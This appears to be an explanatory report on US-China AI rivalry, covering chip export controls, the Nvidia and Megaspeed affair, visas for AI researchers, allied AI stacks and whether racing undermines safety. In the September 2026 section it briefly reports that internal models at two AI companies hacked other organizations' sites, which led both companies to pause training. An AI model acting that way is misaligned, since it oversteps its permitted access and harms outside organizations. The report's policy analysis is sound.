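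The summary does not name a chip, a performance limit or a number of exports. In 2023, Mark and Roberts had used "calibrated" to mean something narrower than a blanket ban. The Commission's wording fits that meaning, but it also fits very different policies. The January rule could be called calibrated because it limits chip performance, quantity and buyers. So could a rule that allowed the H20 and banned the H200, which would be closer to what deBlanc-Knowles wanted, though that was her own view and not the Commission's.

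The calculation above suggests that export controls need to address the quantity of chips at least as much as their performance. Limiting each chip's power does little if a buyer can connect hundreds of thousands of chips. A limit on quantity would need regular review as American companies replace their older chips and Chinese production changes.

### Megaspeed and the fight in Congress

Any such limit also depends on knowing where the chips go. On the morning of Trump's H200 announcement, federal prosecutors in Houston publicized a case against smugglers of the same chip. CNAS says Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A banned user may not need to possess a chip, because it can rent computing power over the internet. Under the January rule, exporters are asked to find out how their customers screen remote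 users, but CNAS doubts that Chinese cloud companies would report customers against Beijing's wishes.

In November 2026, these problems became a political crisis over Nvidia and Megaspeed, a data-center company based in Singapore. Huang resigned after media reports of security risks at Nvidia. The board reinstated him on November 23, saying it had heard from senior government officials and found no risk to national security.

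The Atlantic Council published several responses. The summary of *Beyond the spy scandal* (2026), its November 12 article on Megaspeed and export controls, urges Washington to help companies protect technology and sensitive information from foreign threats, which places some of the responsibility on the government as well as on chipmakers. *Huang is back at Nvidia* (2026), published on November 24, covers the fight over "who controls chip exports" and notes that members of Congress were already calling for a tougher crackdown.

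Huang told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to Newsweek, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, but lawmakers indicated they would keep investigating.

Lawmakers had already proposed ways to take more control of chip exports. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. This would limit the president's power to make another deal like the one on the H200. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. That could help find smuggled chips, although it would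 not reveal who was using a chip remotely.

Analysts in The Star's *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expected the affair to widen the split between Congress and the White House and to increase support in both parties for chip controls. Democrats will lead the Congress that meets in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will expire and have to be reintroduced.

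## AI as great-power competition: strategy, talent and allies

Engelke and Weinstein (2023), in *Global Strategy 2023*, made controls on investment and chips part of a larger plan for "winning the tech race with China". They use "winning" to mean that the United States keeps its technological advantage and competes alongside its allies, so the contest has no obvious end. The Atlantic Council wrote in its launch announcement that the winner could have geopolitical advantages for decades and that China might already be ahead in AI, quantum computing and hypersonic missiles.

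The Atlantic Council's *Winning the tech race with China* (2023) sums up the plan as "protect, promote, and coordinate". Protecting technology means keeping it from China with tools such as export controls. Promoting it means investing at home, and coordinating means working with allies on both. The three parts depend on each other. When export controls reduce American companies' sales in China, public investment can replace some of the lost research money, and agreements with allies can stop foreign competitors from taking over those sales.

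The strategy rests on a year of workshops and some further research. *Assessing China's approach to technological competition with the United States* (Engelke and Weinstein, 2023) describes one of the workshops, where experts and officials discussed how Beijing sees the competition. The meeting was private, so readers cannot check who argued what. The Atlantic Council says the paper also came out of a partnership with Google, which has its own interest in how the United States competes with China. The warning about AI now looks too gloomy, because three years later the Atlantic Council's Commission on AI found that American laboratories still released the most capable models, although the gap was narrowing.

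### Hart's week in Beijing

Hart worried that Washington was underrating China. In the months before November 2025, several congressional staff members had told Hart that "China doesn't innovate", so the United States would stay ahead if it simply cut China off from American technology. Hart then spent a week in Beijing with a delegation from the Atlantic Council and the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, and wrote about the trip in the Council's *Dispatch from Beijing*.

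The delegation toured a factory that used AI and robots, and rode for nearly an hour in driverless taxis made by the Chinese company Pony.ai. Hart had never been in a Waymo, the American equivalent, but members of the group who knew Waymo well thought Pony.ai gave a better ride. Hart concluded that some Chinese technology was at least as good as American technology, and that China was putting AI to use faster. Hart thought American companies worried too much about who would first build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. Hart called deployment "the ultimate success metric" and expected it to depend heavily on price.

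One factory and a taxi ride are enough to refute a claim as sweeping as "China doesn't innovate", but not to show that China deploys AI faster than the United States. The Commission later offered better evidence, reporting that Chinese factories have five times as many robots as American ones, and more than the rest of the world combined. That evidence is still only partial, because many factory robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

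Hart also met Chinese officials who were negotiating with Washington. They were pleased with China's position, partly because of its control over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for motors and electronics. After Beijing restricted rare-earth exports in April 2025, the White House had hurried to settle the dispute. Following the October summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced that China would grant general export licenses, but China's commerce ministry had publicly promised only to suspend its newest restrictions for a year. Hart expected Beijing to license less than Washington hoped and to undercut new mines elsewhere on price, as it had done before. Officials have reasons to sound confident to visitors, but the gap between the two governments' statements supports Hart's doubts about the licenses.

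In March 2026, Hart, Caroline Costello and Samantha Wong examined China's new five-year plan. A plan is good evidence of what Beijing wants its officials to fund, but weaker evidence of what Chinese companies will achieve. The same is true of Beijing's "AI Plus" initiative, which aims for AI to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027. The Commission contrasts this target with Census data showing that 13 percent of American manufacturers use AI, although the Census figure measures actual use rather than a goal.

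Hart advised Washington to put more effort into "running faster". She said export controls were important but no longer enough, and warned against gutting US science funding.

### Visas for AI researchers

The Commission on AI wanted the United States to train more people at home and admit more from abroad. Ray (2026), in *Building talent and institutional readiness*, argues for admitting more. Immigrants are 16 percent of inventors in the United States but produce nearly a quarter of its innovation, measured by patents and their economic value. Sixty percent of the American start-ups on a 2025 *Forbes* list of leading AI companies had foreign-born founders. Other countries are competing for the same people. Canada processes some skilled workers' applications in two weeks, and China has introduced a visa for young scientists.

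| Route | Situation described by the Commission | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers with an employer | Limited places; a $100,000 fee for new petitions from September 2025 | "Sensible" fees, more places, easier changes of employer, and selection that favors AI skills |
| Optional Practical Training, work permission after a degree | Up to three years for science and engineering graduates | A longer period for PhD graduates in AI-related fields |
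| AI innovator visa | Does not exist; the nearest is the O-1, for people of "extraordinary ability" | Quicker decisions, less proof required early in a career, and a direct path to permanent residency |

Suppose that an Indian student finishes a PhD in machine learning at an American university. Three years of work permission allow about three entries in the H-1B lottery, where the odds have recently been below 30 percent. With a 30 percent chance each time, the chance of at least one success is

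1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

About a third of such graduates would run out of time unless they qualified for another visa. The government is now replacing the random draw with a weighted one, so a graduate's odds will depend on which applicants the new system favors. A longer work permit would give graduates more attempts at the lottery, while the innovator visa would let them avoid it.

The Commission criticized the $100,000 fee for discouraging the people the administration's own AI plans required. Ray points out that it especially disrupted small companies and start-ups. A large company can pay it for a valuable researcher, but a start-up may have to use money meant for a second engineer.

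The political case for admitting foreign researchers is harder to make than the economic one. In a 2025 survey that Ray cites, 59 percent of recent graduates found it "very challenging" to get a full-time entry-level job, and some employers planned to eliminate such jobs because of AI. Voters may not want more foreign workers in that market, even if a few hundred exceptional researchers create more jobs than they take. The Commission's answer was a quarterly government report on the jobs that AI creates and destroys.

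The three visa proposals also don't settle whether Chinese citizens would qualify, a question the rivalry makes difficult. China trains many of the world's AI researchers, so excluding its citizens would give up some of the talent the Commission wants, but admitting them would bring more people under the deemed-export rules.

The government needs experts too. It hired two hundred from the private sector in 2024, but many left during the cuts of 2025. Ray recommends paying for graduate degrees in AI in return for at least two years of federal service.

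### An AI stack that allies would accept

An AI stack is everything an AI service depends on, from chips and data centers to models and applications. The Trump administration has been encouraging other countries to adopt the American stack by offering loans and technical help. Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, explain why many are reluctant. A government that runs its hospitals on American AI has to trust every future president not to turn it off during a dispute. Europeans call this fear the "kill switch".

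The Commission therefore proposed an allied stack, to which partners would contribute parts. This would also help address US weaknesses in chip manufacturing, fast memory for AI chips, critical minerals and open models, which anyone can download and run. Washington would agree on safety standards and export rules with its partners, post AI attachés to important embassies and make plans to keep services running in a crisis.

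These ideas address the right fear but may not remove it, because a contingency plan is still a promise from the country that can cut off access. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker's government decides, and China has the better offer in such models. Over 2025, Chinese open models rose from 1.2 to 30 percent of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The Commission called this a share of "global AI use", which is an overstatement, since most people never use OpenRouter. But the developers who do are the kind who choose which models other people's software will run on.

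The Atlantic Council's Commission gave special attention to middle powers, which are countries with enough economic or regional weight to bargain with both Washington and Beijing. The United Arab Emirates trades with both and has used this to attract AI investment. Southeast Asian countries are forming their own AI safety network. The Commission says such countries are determined not to get caught between two great powers or depend on a few foreign companies, and it argues that Washington should therefore build a broader and more flexible coalition.

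The Commission is less flexible elsewhere. It describes US–China relations as "systemic competition" between open-market democracy and authoritarian state-led capitalism, and says that China wants to remake the international system in its own image. It proposes sorting countries into core allies, emerging partners, neutral countries and adversaries, with standards for moving up. One suggested measure of an allied stack is whether its supply chains exclude "authoritarian" technology. By this measure, a country such as Indonesia would count as a problem if it bought American cloud services and ran a Chinese model on them. The Commission would have to relax either this measure or its promise to meet middle powers "where they are".

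### Keeping score

American officials often judge the competition by one number, such as a model's test score. The Commission wanted a national scorecard covering public trust and each of the six subjects it had studied. Some indicators would give early warning, such as longer waits to connect power plants to the grid or a lack of teachers trained in AI. Others, such as productivity, would show results later. For energy, the Commission would track total power capacity, how fast it grows and where it is. For government, it would track how long agencies take to buy and start using AI.

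Other chapters of the report contain figures that could serve as starting points.

| Subject | United States | Comparison or goal |
|---|---|---|
| People excited about AI products | 38% | 79–84% in China, Indonesia and Thailand |
| Federal spending on AI research | About $3.3 billion a year | $32 billion a year, excluding defense |
| Federal program giving researchers compute and data | About $30 million a year | $2.6 billion over six years, or $433 million a year |

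The Commission endorses an older proposal to double the research budget every year until it reaches its goal, which would take four years starting from $3.3 billion. The compute program gets about 7 percent of the funding its planners recommended. That is probably the most useful figure in the table, because Congress can change the program's funding directly.

Public trust in AI is harder to interpret. The Commission thinks Americans' distrust will slow the use of AI, and it may be right. But a higher trust score isn't always better, since people should distrust an unsafe product. People in China may also hesitate to criticize a national priority in a survey.

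The Commission assigned no weights to the scorecard's indicators. If American models improved while public trust fell, two officials could read the same scorecard and disagree about whether the country was ahead. A month earlier, Congress's audit office, the GAO, had also published a framework for judging American competitiveness in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the government may need to choose between frameworks before it can collect any data.

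### September 2026

Kempe once wrote about AI almost purely as a contest. In the Atlantic Council's *It’s time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, he warned that losing American leadership "could have generational consequences" and that the outcome would decide whether global norms would reflect authoritarian or democratic values.

By September 2026, AI looked more dangerous. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organizations' sites, and both companies paused training, according to the Center for American Progress. The leaders of several AI companies then made commitments about slowing down, which Atlantic Council experts assessed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

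On September 14, with Xi about to visit Washington, Kempe published *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (Atlantic Council, 2026). The column's summary puts the threat from the most advanced AI at the top of the summit's agenda. The earlier column had warned that China might win the race, while this one treats AI itself as a danger that Trump needs to discuss with Xi.

The title of a separate Atlantic Council article that day, *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), continues, "Don't count them out either." In *AI Safety*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis a week later, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little agreement. The result was modest, with Axios reporting that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. These could prevent a misunderstanding, but they don't slow AI development.

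In June, the Commission had cited the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as an example of American leadership and urged Washington to unite its allies around a similar purpose, including countering Chinese influence. But the Soviet Union helped write that treaty, so by that precedent a serious agreement on AI would need China's signature.

### Does racing make AI less safe?

Critics of the race framing think it produces bad policy at home as well as abroad. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done in Washington. The article says that some who promote the race want government contracts or looser regulation, and that the race framing crowds out useful policy and international cooperation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that aggressive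 American policy could set off a conflict and undo progress toward global safety rules.

The timing fits their argument. In the first half of 2025, governments shifted their focus from AI's risks to investment and adoption, as the Atlantic Council noted at the time. Washington removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. But governments also wanted economic growth, so rivalry with China may not have been the main cause of this shift.

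The Commission replies that safety helps a country compete, because a serious accident could set the industry back by years. It recommends common testing standards and a system for the United States, its allies and its partners to share information about AI risks in real time. A Chinese laboratory that discovered a dangerous flaw would have to send its warning some other way, such as through the new incident channel.

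The deeper disagreement is about what each country expects of the other. Writing in Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong reject the comparison with chicken, the game in which two drivers race toward a cliff and the first to swerve loses. One country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, and anyone can run DeepSeek's models. They also invoke the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The table gives invented values for the United States in such a game.

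| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that China slows down is p, slowing down is worth 4p to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is therefore better only when p is above two-thirds. But if racing alone gained the United States 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p whatever China does.

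The two sides can disagree about how good or bad each outcome would be, or about how likely China is to keep going if America slows down. The Commission warned that it could be catastrophic if an adversary got game-changing AI tools for cyberattacks first, which makes falling behind look very dangerous and racing attractive. Alvin Wang Graylin, interviewed in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, disputes the likelihood, calling the belief that China would keep going "complete BS". Neither Graylin nor his opponents can prove their case from past behavior, because the United States has never offered to slow down and waited to see what China did. It would help if each country could check on the other, since Washington would no longer have to guess. Anthropic has asked for a "verifiable" way to coordinate the pace of development for a similar reason.

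Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear war while remaining enemies. It also cites Biden and Xi's agreement in late 2024 that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. These examples show that rivals can make agreements, although AI training runs are harder to count than missiles.

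### A race without a finish line

Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described the contest as having "no clear prize or finish line" and victories in earlier technology races as short-lived. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argued in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* that neither country can achieve true dominance. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are also competing in different areas from American ones, partly because of the limits on their industry. The United States could lead in the most capable models while China leads in robots and cheap open models, which would make it hard to name a winner.

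Council authors have accepted much of this. Hart wanted companies to care less about reaching artificial general intelligence first. The Commission wrote that AI has no single "Sputnik moment" and that success will take generations to measure. But it still urged the country to "win the race to diffuse AI throughout society".

A lead in AI can still be useful even if the competition has no end point. If American companies build a model that finds software flaws six months before a Chinese company does, banks and power companies have six months to repair their systems. The Commission defends the American lead as a way to gain time for defense. The benefit depends on banks and power companies making the repairs, and it disappears if someone steals the model or its developer releases it too early.
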